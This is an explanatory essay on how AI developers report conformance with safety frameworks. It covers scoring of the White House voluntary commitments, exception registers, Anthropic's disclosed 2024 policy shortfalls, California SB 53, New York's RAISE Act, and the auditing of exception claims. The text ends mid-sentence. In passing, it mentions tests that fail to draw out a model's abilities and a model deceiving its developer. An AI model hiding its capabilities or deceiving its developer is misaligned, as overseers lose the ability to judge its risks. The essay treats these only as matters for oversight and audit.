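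In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They rated 16 companies on each question, giving 480 ratings, and used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers rated every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

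A company scored 1 or 0 on each question, with no credit for partial compliance. Adobe, for instance, had its own staff attack its Firefly image generator, but it scored 0 for internal testing because it was unclear which risks the attacks covered. Amazon disclosed that people and automated tools had attacked its models, but it scored 0 for reporting on this testing because it left out the results.

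Companies also scored 0 where there was no public evidence. This is harsh, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that protected its weights well but kept quiet about it would score the same as one that did nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that secrecy about security can be reasonable, but argue that it is fair to judge companies that make such prominent public promises on what they disclose. They also found that at least one company had satisfied each question on weight security, which suggests that the others could disclose more than they do.

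If a question about marking sound and images did not apply to a company, the company scored 1 on it. Anthropic made no models that produce sound or images, so it received all four points for marking them.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, and Apple came last with 13.3. The companies did best on marking sound and images, with an average of 92.2 per cent, but that figure includes free points for companies that don't make models that generate either. The average among the eight companies that do was 83.9 per cent.

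Awarding points for questions that do not apply affects the ranking too. Anthropic scored on 24 of the 30 questions, but four of those did not apply to it. Without them, it would have 20 out of 26, or 76.9 per cent, almost level with Google's published 76.7 per cent.

Weight security had the lowest average, which Wang and colleagues report as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The gap seems to come from Palantir, which they list among the companies that scored 0 but give full marks in their table of scores. A score of 0 for Palantir makes the average 16.7 per cent, and full marks make it 22.9 per cent. With only 16 companies and three questions, one company's rating can move the industry average by about 6 percentage points.

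A company could score 1 without doing everything it had promised, because some commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Adobe, by contrast, got no credit for tests it had carried out. Both decisions follow from the scoring rules, but readers can't see this difference from the two companies' totals alone.

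The two raters initially agreed on 363 of the 480 ratings, or 75.6 per cent. They disagreed largely because the commitments were ambiguous and the companies' documents varied in detail. The W3C draft cites similar findings for accessibility auditors, who agreed on about 70 to 75 per cent of their judgements. Even experienced auditors working separately could not reach 80 per cent agreement. Differences of a few points between companies' scores therefore mean very little.

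The study's average of 53 per cent is best read as meaning that companies had publicly documented about half of what they promised. They may have done some of the rest in private. A clearer label would separate "not shown" from "not met". Stelling and colleagues' ratings of company frameworks allowed partial credit, which solves the problem of half-finished work but does not make this distinction.

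Companies' ratings of themselves are not obviously more reliable. Meta said that it had fulfilled the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce credited itself for a programme that rewards outsiders who find security flaws, without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues prefer Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. A reader can dispute an entry on such a list much more easily than a general statement that the company takes its commitments seriously.

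### One developer, five percentages

The choices that affected these scores also affect the invented example. Of the standard's 40 requirements, the developer met 34, had exceptions for two and failed one, and the other three did not apply. The developer could calculate its score in at least five ways.

| What the developer counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements in the standard | 34 ÷ 40 | 85.0% |
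| Only requirements that apply | 34 ÷ 37 | 91.9% |
| All requirements, with inapplicable ones treated as met | 37 ÷ 40 | 92.5% |
| Only requirements that apply and have no exception | 34 ÷ 35 | 97.1% |
| Only requirements that apply, with exceptions treated as met | 36 ÷ 37 | 97.3% |

All of these calculations use accurate numbers, but the developer would naturally prefer the last. The first is unfair to the developer, which had nothing to do under three of the requirements. The third gives it credit for those three, as Wang and colleagues did for companies that made no sound or images. In the last two, the score rises whenever the developer obtains an exception, which gives it a bad incentive to seek more of them.

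The second calculation is the best of the five. It leaves out requirements that don't apply and counts only what the developer did. It also doesn't depend on whether the exceptions were justified. A reviewer should refuse Exception A if the developer merely wanted to keep its launch date. Refusing it would lower the fourth score from 97.1 to 94.4 per cent (34 ÷ 36) and the fifth from 97.3 to 94.6 per cent (35 ÷ 37). The second would stay at 91.9 per cent, because the testers had 8 days with the model either way.

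Even this percentage does not show which requirements the developer missed. A second developer with the same two exceptions might keep an excellent incident log but never test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. It would also meet 34 of 37 requirements and score 91.9 per cent, but anyone choosing between the two models would want to know about the missing test.

The drafter could try to fix this by giving important requirements more weight. If the incident log counted as five requirements, the first developer would score 34 out of 41, or 82.9 per cent. If it counted as ten, the score would be 73.9 per cent, and there is no obvious way to choose between the two weights. The W3C draft mentions research into measures that could complement a count of failures, such as how severe a barrier is or how long a visitor takes to complete a task. Severity is worth reporting in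 AI too, though a sentence about the missing test would tell readers more than a weighted score.

Drafters can also change a score without meaning to. If they split one requirement that the developer meets into ten smaller ones, the developer's score rises from 91.9 to 93.5 per cent (43 ÷ 46), even though the model is no safer. For the same reason, percentages from two different standards are not comparable.

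A count is still a useful summary if the list of shortfalls comes with it. "34 of 37" is better than "91.9 per cent" because it shows how few requirements there are and doesn't suggest more precision than the assessor can deliver. If the assessor had judged two requirements differently, the percentage would have moved by more than five points.

### What the developer could honestly say

W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0* does not require anyone to make a conformance claim, but any claim must give the date, the title and version of the guidelines, the level achieved and the pages covered. An AI developer should similarly give the date, the version of the standard and the version of the model. Models and standards both change, and a claim about last year's model may be useless to someone buying this year's.

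The developer in the example could publish this statement:

> On 1 October 2026 an assessor checked version 1.0 of our model against version 2 of the Testing Standard. The model does not conform to the standard. We met 34 of the 37 requirements that apply to us. We did not keep the required incident log, and we have no exception for it. We have exceptions for the other two unmet requirements. Outside testers had 8 working days with the model before release instead of 20, and we have withheld our full biological test results from the public because the details could help someone make a weapon.

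The statement gives the verdict before the count, because a reader who stops after "we met 34" would otherwise miss it. It describes the incident log before the exceptions because no exception covers that failure. It also gives the number of days, which is more informative than "limited outside testing".

For a product page, the developer could shorten this to "Does not conform: 34 of 37 applicable requirements met, 2 excepted, 1 unmet (incident log)", with a link to the full statement. If a reviewer refuses Exception A, the developer should change the label to "1 excepted, 2 unmet (incident log, time for outside testers)".

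The following statement would mislead:

> Our model achieves 97 per cent compliance with the Testing Standard.

The developer can defend the 97 per cent figure with either of the last two rows of the table. But it has not said how it calculated the figure, so readers will probably assume that it did 97 per cent of what the standard requires. They will also take the other 3 per cent for a rounding error, when it is a missing incident log.

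A second misleading statement contains no number:

> We tested our model for biological risks in accordance with the Testing Standard.

The statement may be literally true, since the developer did run the tests. But it mentions only a part of the standard that went well, and using the standard's name implies that the model passed. CFA Institute bans describing a method of calculation as "consistent" with its standards to prevent claims of this kind. The developer could fix the sentence by adding that the model as a whole does not conform.

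### Whether to have a single pass mark

A drafter could avoid most of these problems by allowing only two labels, "conforms" and "does not conform". Customers would understand them at once. A developer could not improve its score by choosing which requirements to count, and a developer that missed only one requirement would have a strong reason to meet it. With partial labels, the developer in the example might decide that "34 of 37" looks good enough and never start an incident log. The investment standards show that a voluntary scheme can keep an all-or-nothing rule, and by June 2019 CFA Institute had partners promoting the standards in more than 40 countries and regions.

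The main objection to using only two labels is that they give very little information when nobody passes. None of the 16 companies in the White House study met all 30 criteria, even though some of the scoring was generous. If passing required all 30, OpenAI, which met 25, would have had the same label as Apple, which met four. Companies that see no prospect of passing may also stop trying or press the drafters to lower the pass mark.

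However, this argument supports publishing the details, which a framework can require without weakening the word "conforms". It can reserve that word for developers that meet every applicable requirement, and require all others to list what they missed. OpenAI and Apple would then both be labeled "does not conform", but their lists would look very different. This differs from the investment rule in one respect, because a developer that falls short would have to say how, whereas an investment firm has to keep quiet.

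A developer whose only shortfalls are covered by valid exceptions is harder to label. If the example developer had kept its log, it would have met 35 of 37 requirements and had exceptions for the other two. MISRA would let a software project in this position claim compliance, as long as the rules concerned allow deviations. CFA Institute would not let an investment firm say that it complied "except for" two requirements.

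The two rules can be reconciled, because an investment firm that wrote "except for" would be choosing its own exceptions, while a MISRA project needs a recorded justification and someone's approval. A framework could therefore allow a third label, "conforms with exceptions", if someone independent of the developer has approved every exception and the developer lists them next to the label. A developer that approves its own exceptions should have to say that it does not conform. This may seem severe for a company with two small, well-justified shortfalls, but the company can still list them for readers to judge, and the rule would give it a reason to find an outside reviewer.

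Somebody also has to enforce the wording. CFA Institute owns "GIPS" as a registered trademark and encourages regulators to consider action against firms that falsely claim compliance. An AI standards body could also register the name of its standard and object when a developer misuses it. No outside body has that power over a framework a company wrote for itself. The company can at least put its labelling rules in the framework before it assesses its first model, so it can't wait for the result and then choose the calculation that makes it look best.

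## What must be disclosed about an exception

In the invented example, the developer's short label linked to a statement that described each exception in about a sentence. That is enough for most customers, but anyone who wants to know whether the exceptions were justified will need the exception register.

### The register, field by field

An outsider should be able to tell from a register entry what the developer promised, what it did instead and who agreed to the exception. An auditor or regulator should see every field below in full, but the public can be shown less.

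| Field | What the developer records | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and status | A permanent number, and whether the exception is requested, refused, in force or ended | Everything for exceptions in force or ended; only the number of refusals |
| Requirement | The exact words and the version of the framework | Everything |
| Scope | The models, products and dates that the exception covers | Everything, though an unreleased model can go unnamed |
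| Shortfall | What the developer did and did not do, in numbers where possible | Everything |
| Reason | The permitted ground and the facts behind it | The ground and a summary of the facts |
| Evidence | Test records, invitations to testers, quotes from suppliers, legal advice | A list of the kinds of evidence |
| Substitute measure | What the developer does instead, and what this fails to cover | Enough to judge whether it serves the same purpose |
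| Remaining risk | The harm that the shortfall could allow, and how sure the developer is | The conclusion and the degree of confidence |
| Decision | Who asked, who approved, when, and who disagreed | The approving body, the date and any dissent |
| End | A date, or an event that will certainly happen | Everything |
| History | Every change to the entry, with its date | Every change to a published field |

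Developers will be most tempted to blur the shortfall, which is why that field asks for numbers.

Without the history field, a developer could overwrite an entry to extend a 30-day exception to 90 days without anyone noticing. Ended exceptions should also stay visible in an archive. Otherwise a developer that took six short exceptions to the same requirement, one after another, would always appear to have only one.

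The public has little use for the details of refused exception requests. If the developer then met the requirement, there is no shortfall to report, and if it didn't, the failure belongs in the conformance statement. An auditor should see the refusals, because a reviewer who has never refused a request may not be examining them closely. The missing incident log in the example doesn't belong in the register, since nobody approved an exception for it.

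Staff need to see more of the register than the public does because they are the people most likely to know that an entry is false. A tester who had the model for 6 days will notice an entry that claims 8. Everyone who works on a requirement should therefore see the whole entry, except for hazardous details outside their own work. Anthropic does something similar with its Risk Reports, which are periodic public accounts of the dangers of its models. It gives the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance. Until July 2026 its policy promised the full text to everyone with that clearance, but Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The expertise of the people who get the full text matters more than their number, since employees who don't know biology would probably not spot a mistake in a biology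 test.

### When to disclose

A developer that knows about an exception before release should give the entry to the auditor first, then publish it by the day of release, when customers decide whether to use the model.

The developer should also republish the whole register on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, even if nothing has changed. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether there are no new exceptions or the developer has stopped updating the page.

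Some shortfalls are discovered only later, for instance when a developer finds that a substitute measure stopped working weeks ago. These need a deadline that runs from discovery. California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York law will give them 72 hours. A framework could use both numbers, with 72 hours to tell the auditor and 15 days to tell the public. It should also copy New York's rule that the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, because then a developer can't postpone its report by prolonging the investigation.

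Anthropic relies mainly on the fixed reporting cycle. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep the safeguard as described or to track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. The later report must also cover temporary deviations and explain how they affected the overall level of risk. Anthropic also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

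This commitment is stronger than a promise to disclose only the deviations that turned out badly. But Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy, and it can take a long time to report them. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report has to be complete only up to a cutoff date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic suspends a safeguard the day after the cutoff, it can leave this out of the upcoming report, and the next one may come six months later. The public could therefore wait about seven months to find out, by which time many customers will have moved to a newer model. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it has not promised to list deviations there.

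Anthropic has different rules for cases where its staff report a breach of the policy. It promises to investigate each report promptly and to update its board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board and "may provide public notice", so public notice is optional even for the most important breaches. Anthropic may want time to repair a security hole before attackers hear of it, which is a good reason for delay, but a rule letting it postpone the notice until the repair is finished would be enough.

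### Four shortfalls from 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed four shortfalls.

| What Anthropic did | Its explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time allowed better tests | Extended the interval to six months and clarified its definition |
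| Replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy | The new tests were better, and the policy was ambiguous about whether it needed an update | Removed the ambiguity |
| Left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests | The risk of badly underestimating the models was low | Began to track such gaps |
| In one domain, did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy | Its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence | Noted the problem in the new policy |

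Anthropic mentioned no prior approval for any of these, so they look like unmet requirements rather than exceptions. It concluded that all four posed minimal risk.

The disclosure was useful because some of it was specific enough for readers to dispute. Few people would worry about a three-day delay. The third shortfall is more serious, since a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. The missing techniques included letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts, and a determined attacker would try both.

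Anthropic did not name the domain in the fourth case, say how many tests were weak in the third, or name anyone outside the company who agreed that the risk was minimal. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published the same day, described the problems more mildly. The detailed page said that tests "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", while the announcement said that they might have drawn out "slightly better model performance" and did not mention the safety margin. The announcement did link to the fuller list.

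In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing or clarifying the rule. After missing its three-month testing interval by three days, it extended the interval to six months. That is a large extension for such a short delay, but Anthropic had also found that the three-month schedule led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. With a register, the teams could have requested a short extension before the deadline, and readers could have judged that request separately from the question of how often to test.

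### How California turns a promise into a duty

When Anthropic disclosed those shortfalls, no California law required it to follow its own policy. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, changed this for large frontier developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines these as developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

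Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages models used only internally. SB 53 largely lets the developer decide how strict each approach is, but the developer must then follow what it wrote. The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI is based on this duty.

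The law therefore makes the wording of an exception clause more important. If a framework requires 20 days of outside testing and allows no exceptions, a developer that gives 8 days has broken the law. If the framework has a procedure for exceptions and the developer follows it, the developer has probably complied. If the framework requires outside testing only "where practicable", a breach would be hard to prove. A developer's lawyers could reasonably prefer the last version, a perverse result for a law meant to increase transparency.

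The duty also applies only to the document the developer publishes as its framework under the law. Anthropic writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but that separate compliance frameworks address SB 53's specific definitions. Breaching the voluntary policy therefore does not automatically violate SB 53.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would reveal many of the unannounced changes that let a developer avoid needing an exception, but a reader who checks the framework on the day of a release may still find the old text. Anthropic's promise to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect is better on this point.

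At or before each release, large developers must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and "other steps taken" to fulfil the framework. The list does not include steps that the developer skipped. For Exception A, the developer might satisfy the requirement by reporting that outsiders tested the model for 8 days, without adding that the standard required 20.

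The rule against false statements fills part of this gap. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer that skipped a required test without permission and then announced "we followed our framework" would break this rule. If it said nothing about the test, it might not break the rule, unless its silence made some other statement misleading.

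The rule does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that the company had done all its tests, but never asked, might not meet the reasonableness requirement. A well-kept register would help the developer show what it had checked before it made the claim.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents or failure to follow its framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Bad publicity or the loss of a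 government customer would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine.

Employees can help expose a false register entry. SB 53 protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so the public might learn of a problem only through an anonymised annual summary or a lawsuit.

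SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so a developer that advertises conformance it does not have may also face claims under general consumer-protection law.

### How New York differs

New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same kind of framework and transparency report as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The firm says the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and a later one $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the $1 million as a starting point, so developers should check the statute before relying on either summary. New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protections.

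The difference most relevant to exceptions is that New York will have an office within its Department of Financial Services with broad power to write rules. Morrison Foerster notes that the office may add reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps require every large developer to publish an exception register in a standard format. California gave its agency no such general power, so the legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to require the same.

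Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but neither deadline covers an ordinary missed requirement, such as forgetting to run a test. A critical safety incident involves death, injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk.

### Whether explanations inform anyone

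A register is useful only if people can learn something from the reasons in it. Rules that allow exceptions if reasons are given are often called "comply or explain". The best-known example is the UK Corporate Governance Code, which lets listed companies depart from a provision if they explain why. The danger is that companies will copy safe wording from one another without giving their actual reasons.

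An explanation is too general if another developer could paste it into its own register without changing a word. For example, "We limited external testing owing to operational constraints" is too general. "Two of the three laboratories we invited on 3 August had no free staff before October, and we did not postpone the release" is specific enough, although a reviewer might well refuse the exception after reading it.

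The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) sets standards that many companies use to report on their environmental and social effects. It accepts only four reasons for leaving out required information: the requirement is not applicable, the law prohibits disclosure, the information is confidential, or the information is unavailable or incomplete. The company must also explain the reason it gives. If information is unavailable, the company must describe what it is doing to obtain it and how long this will take.

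A closed list makes it easier to count and compare reasons across companies. But GRI's four reasons group together cases that a register for an AI framework should separate. A developer that cites the law or confidentiality may have done the work properly, while one that cites missing information may never have run the test. A customer should worry much more about a missing test, and GRI is right to ask for a plan and a date when information is missing.

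AI developers also have a reason that is not on GRI's list: publication could help someone cause harm. SB 53 permits redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires the developer to describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the underlying concern allows, and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

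Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible reasons for redacting a Risk Report, but adds that there may be others. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic only "aims" to give a brief justification, and warns that this will often be very high-level, so a reader may learn that something is missing without learning what kind of thing it is. SB 53 is stricter on both counts, though only for documents that a developer publishes to comply with it. An outside reviewer who can read the hidden text would have to judge whether a redaction was reasonable.

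### Danger, trade secrets and candour

Some developers will object that a register gives away too much, and for a few fields the objection is strong. An entry that names the exact safeguard a model lacks helps attackers, and one that explains why a biological test was too dangerous to publish may reveal the dangerous part. Developers should be able to withhold such details, or delay publishing them until they have fixed the problem. They can nearly always publish the requirement, the approving body and the end date.

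Commercial secrecy justifies withholding less. A competitor could learn something valuable from a developer's training methods or the design of its test equipment, but very little from knowing that outside testers had 8 days. That number is embarrassing rather than secret, and SB 53's requirement that a redaction be "necessary" to protect a trade secret is a sensible way to distinguish the two.

The objection that disclosure penalises candour is harder to answer. A developer that publishes two exceptions will look worse than a rival that never checked whether it needed any. Journalists will quote the register, and competitors may use it in sales pitches. SB 53 adds a legal risk, because a frank account of a missed requirement could be evidence that the developer failed to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and the law contains no explicit reduction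 for developers that report themselves. If a company today found shortfalls like those Anthropic disclosed in 2024, its lawyers might advise it to disclose less than Anthropic did.

Outsiders can reduce this problem by counting silence against a company, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored companies on the White House commitments. Under their rules, a company could not improve its score by withholding information. Customers could demand a register of exceptions from every supplier, including those that claim to have none.

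Frameworks and regulators can also treat a shortfall more leniently if the developer reported it promptly and before anyone else found it. They shouldn't excuse it entirely, because a developer could then skip any test and report the omission on the day of release. A developer can protect itself better by writing a proper exception procedure into its framework and using it before the deadline, so that it discloses a permitted exception rather than a breach. Disclosure may still do the developer some harm, but much less than being caught concealing the exception would.

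### The public entry for Exception B

The developer in the invented example can say more than it might think about the biological test results it is withholding. Its public entry could read as follows, with some further invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and status | Exception B, in force |
| Requirement | "The developer shall publish the full results of its tests for biological risk." (Testing Standard, version 2) |
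| Scope | Version 1.0 of our model, from its release |
| Shortfall | We ran all 12 required tests. We have published the purpose of each test, its general method, who ran it and the verdict. We have withheld the questions, the model's answers and the scores for individual steps. |
| Results | The model stayed below the standard's danger threshold in 11 tests. One result was unclear, so we treated the threshold as crossed and applied the stronger safeguards that the standard then requires. |
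| Reason | Public safety. The answers contain technical advice, and the scores show at which steps the model helps most. We considered publishing the scores alone, but both outside reviewers advised against it. |
| Evidence | Full test records, the reviewers' reports and our assessment of what each part would reveal |
| Substitute measure | Two specialists with no financial interest in our company read the full results. We have published their conclusions, including one reviewer's view that two of the tests were too easy. |
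| Remaining risk | We believe that withholding the details does not make the model more dangerous. However, other scientists cannot check our work, and two reviewers may have missed an error. |
| Decision | Approved by the standards body's exceptions panel on 24 September 2026, without dissent |
| End | 31 March 2027 |
| History | First published on the day of release; no changes |

The entry includes a results field, which the general register doesn't need. Without it, a developer could use the exception to hide the most important finding, which is whether the model is dangerous. Developers with alarming results have the strongest motive to call them too hazardous to publish. Developers should therefore have to publish the verdict on every test, even when they withhold everything else about it.

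In rare cases, even disclosing a verdict may be hazardous, for example if the test's title would reveal an unfamiliar way to make a weapon. The developer could then identify the test by number instead of title and still report whether the model crossed the threshold.

One reviewer's criticism makes the entry more believable, but it is also the part a developer would most like to cut. A framework should therefore require the developer to publish the reviewers' conclusions verbatim, with only the hazardous details removed. Readers still have to trust that the two specialists were competent and saw everything.

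## How to audit an exception claim

Most readers of the public entry for Exception B must take the developer's word that it ran all 12 biological tests and that two specialists read the full results. An auditor can ask for the test records and call the specialists to check whether the developer told the truth and kept to the terms of the exception. The auditor should not be the reviewer who decided in advance whether the developer could miss the requirement, because someone who approved an exception in March will be slow to criticise it in December.

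### Six questions in order

The auditor can work through the six questions below in order, to avoid weighing evidence for an exception that the framework never allowed.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the register complete? | Test logs, release checklists, access records and staff interviews, compared with the register | The developer has an unmet requirement that it did not disclose |
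| Did the framework permit the exception? | The framework's text on the day the requirement fell due | The requirement was unmet from the start |
| Did the right body approve it in time? | The dated request, the minutes and the release date | The requirement was unmet at least until the approval |
| Does the evidence support the reason? | Invitations to testers, suppliers' quotes, test records, schedules | The exception was unjustified |
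| Does the substitute measure work? | The auditor's own tests and samples of the measure's results | People lack the protection that the developer promised |
| Is the exception still in force? | The end date or event, compared with what the developer does now | The requirement has been unmet since the exception ended |

The auditor needs the framework as it read when the developer departed from it, because the developer may have changed the text since. Otherwise a company could skip a test in May, add an exception that covers it in June and pass its audit in July.

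Dates in a register are also easy to change, so the auditor should compare them with records the product team does not control, such as board minutes or emails that outside testers received. A late approval may have good reasons behind it, but it only shows that somebody agreed to what the team had already done. Emergency repairs are different if the framework lets directors give provisional approval within hours.

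The auditor applies the same tests of infeasibility as the reviewer, but with hindsight. It would be unfair to condemn an exception because a laboratory unexpectedly had free staff, so the auditor should ask what the developer knew at the time or could have learned with a few phone calls.

A written description of a substitute measure does not show that the measure works. Suppose a developer skipped some testing and promised closer monitoring of users instead. The auditor could send the model a few dangerous requests without warning the monitoring team, then record how many the team noticed and how quickly.

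### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Unrecorded exceptions are the hardest to find because they leave no reason, approver or date to check. Often nobody decided to make an exception. For example, an engineer who is short of time may skip a test, intending to run it later, and the model goes on sale without it. The register may still look complete because the people who keep it never heard about the skipped test.

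An auditor who starts from the register can only check whether its entries are true. To find missing entries, the auditor has to start from the requirements and ask for proof that the developer met each one. If a requirement has neither proof nor an entry in the register, either an exception went unrecorded or the file was badly kept. The developer in the invented example has only 37 applicable requirements, so the auditor could check all of them. The best proof is records produced automatically or by people with no reason to protect the launch, such as computing logs that show which tests ran or the outside testers' timesheets.

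Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting. An audit in the narrow sense compares a company's records with the activities they describe. Assurance also examines how the company produces those records, partly by gathering feedback from employees and watching how the organisation behaves. Only assurance is likely to turn up the engineer's forgotten test. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The results are encouraging, but neither tool is much like an advanced general-purpose model, and the trials did not test whether the method finds hidden exceptions.

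The auditor also has to look beyond the best-known product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that a company controls its main model well but misses a riskier one. Companies keep many versions, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Exceptions may well be more common in these versions, since customers don't see them.

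### How many exceptions to examine

An auditor with two exceptions to check should examine both thoroughly. A standards body that oversees several developers might have 60 on file, and interviewing staff and rerunning tests for each would take a long time. Its auditor can still read all 60 entries but may have to choose which ones to investigate in depth.

Suppose that 6 of the 60 are unjustified and the auditor picks 15 at random. The sample misses all six only if they are all among the 45 exceptions left out. The chance that the first is among them is 45 in 60. If it is, 44 of the remaining 59 places are also outside the sample, and so on:

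45/60 × 44/59 × 43/58 × 42/57 × 41/56 × 40/55 ≈ 0.163

The auditor therefore has about a 16 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. With a sample of 30, the chance is much smaller:

30/60 × 29/59 × 28/58 × 27/57 × 26/56 × 25/55 ≈ 0.012

That is about 1.2 per cent. But these figures cover only the chance of finding at least one bad exception. On average, a sample of 15 contains 1.5 of the six bad exceptions and a sample of 30 contains three, so an auditor who finds even one should examine more exceptions.

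Random sampling is much worse at finding a single dangerous case, because it gives a skipped weapons test the same chance of selection as a form filed late. If one of the 60 exceptions conceals a serious hazard, a sample of 15 will miss it 75 per cent of the time, and a sample of 30 will miss it half the time.

The auditor should therefore choose some exceptions by risk, such as exceptions to tests for dangerous capabilities, those the developer has renewed several times, and those directors approved the night before a launch. With time for 30, the auditor might take the 10 that look most dangerous and pick 20 at random from the other 50. If the serious hazard is among the 10, the auditor is certain to examine it. If all six unjustified exceptions are among the other 50, the chance of missing every one rises from 1.2 to about 3.7 per cent (30/50 × 29/49 × 28/48 × 27/47 × 26/46 × 25/45), which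 seems acceptable.

The random part is still necessary because developers can guess which entries will attract attention and prepare those files with more care, and auditors can be wrong about what is dangerous. These calculations are also valid only if the auditor recognises a bad exception when examining it. Sampling the register cannot find exceptions that nobody recorded.

### From findings to an opinion

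Financial auditors express their conclusions in a few standard forms, which would work for AI with little change.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor had enough evidence and found nothing important wrong |
| Qualified | The claim holds "except for" an important error, or a gap in the evidence, that affects only part of it |
| Adverse | The errors are so serious or widespread that the claim as a whole is wrong |
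| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion |

An unqualified opinion is the best result a company can get. A developer with something to hide might prefer a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion, to an adverse opinion, because a disclaimer sounds neutral. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a developer won't show the evidence for an exception, the auditor should assume that the evidence is poor and treat the exception as unjustified. If the refusals cover most of the audit, the auditor should issue a disclaimer and state who refused what.

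These opinions depend on materiality, meaning whether a finding is important enough to change the mind of someone relying on the audit. An auditor of a company's accounts can start with a sum of money, but AI has no such unit. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new certification.

To judge whether a finding matters, an auditor could adapt a definition that Anthropic wrote for a different purpose. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public report is "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk, so that readers could not meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions. The auditor could ask whether the same researcher would consider the finding important. The three-day delay that Anthropic disclosed in 2024 probably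 would not qualify, but the missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities probably would, unless Anthropic could show that they made little difference to the results.

Small findings can add up. One exception that shortens outside testing by a day may not matter, but ten of them could leave a model barely tested. Concealment should count as material even if the hidden shortfall was trivial, because it gives the auditor less reason to trust the rest of the register. Auditors should write down their threshold for materiality before they see any results, because an auditor who wants to keep a client can nearly always find a reason to call an awkward finding minor.

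### The opinion on the invented developer

The developer met 34 of its 37 applicable requirements, obtained exceptions for two and kept no incident log. Suppose the auditor reads the withheld biological results and finds that they match the published verdicts. Exception B is then sound, because the standards body approved it before release, the two specialists confirm what they read, and the end date has not passed.

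The evidence doesn't support Exception A, for outside testing time, even though somebody approved it. The developer could have shared an earlier version of the model and had no good reason not to. The auditor should therefore count one valid exception and two unmet requirements.

Both failures are material. Testers with 8 days instead of 20 could easily have missed a dangerous ability, and without a log nobody can readily see what went wrong after release. But the failures affect two requirements, while the evidence for the other 35 holds up. The right opinion is therefore qualified:

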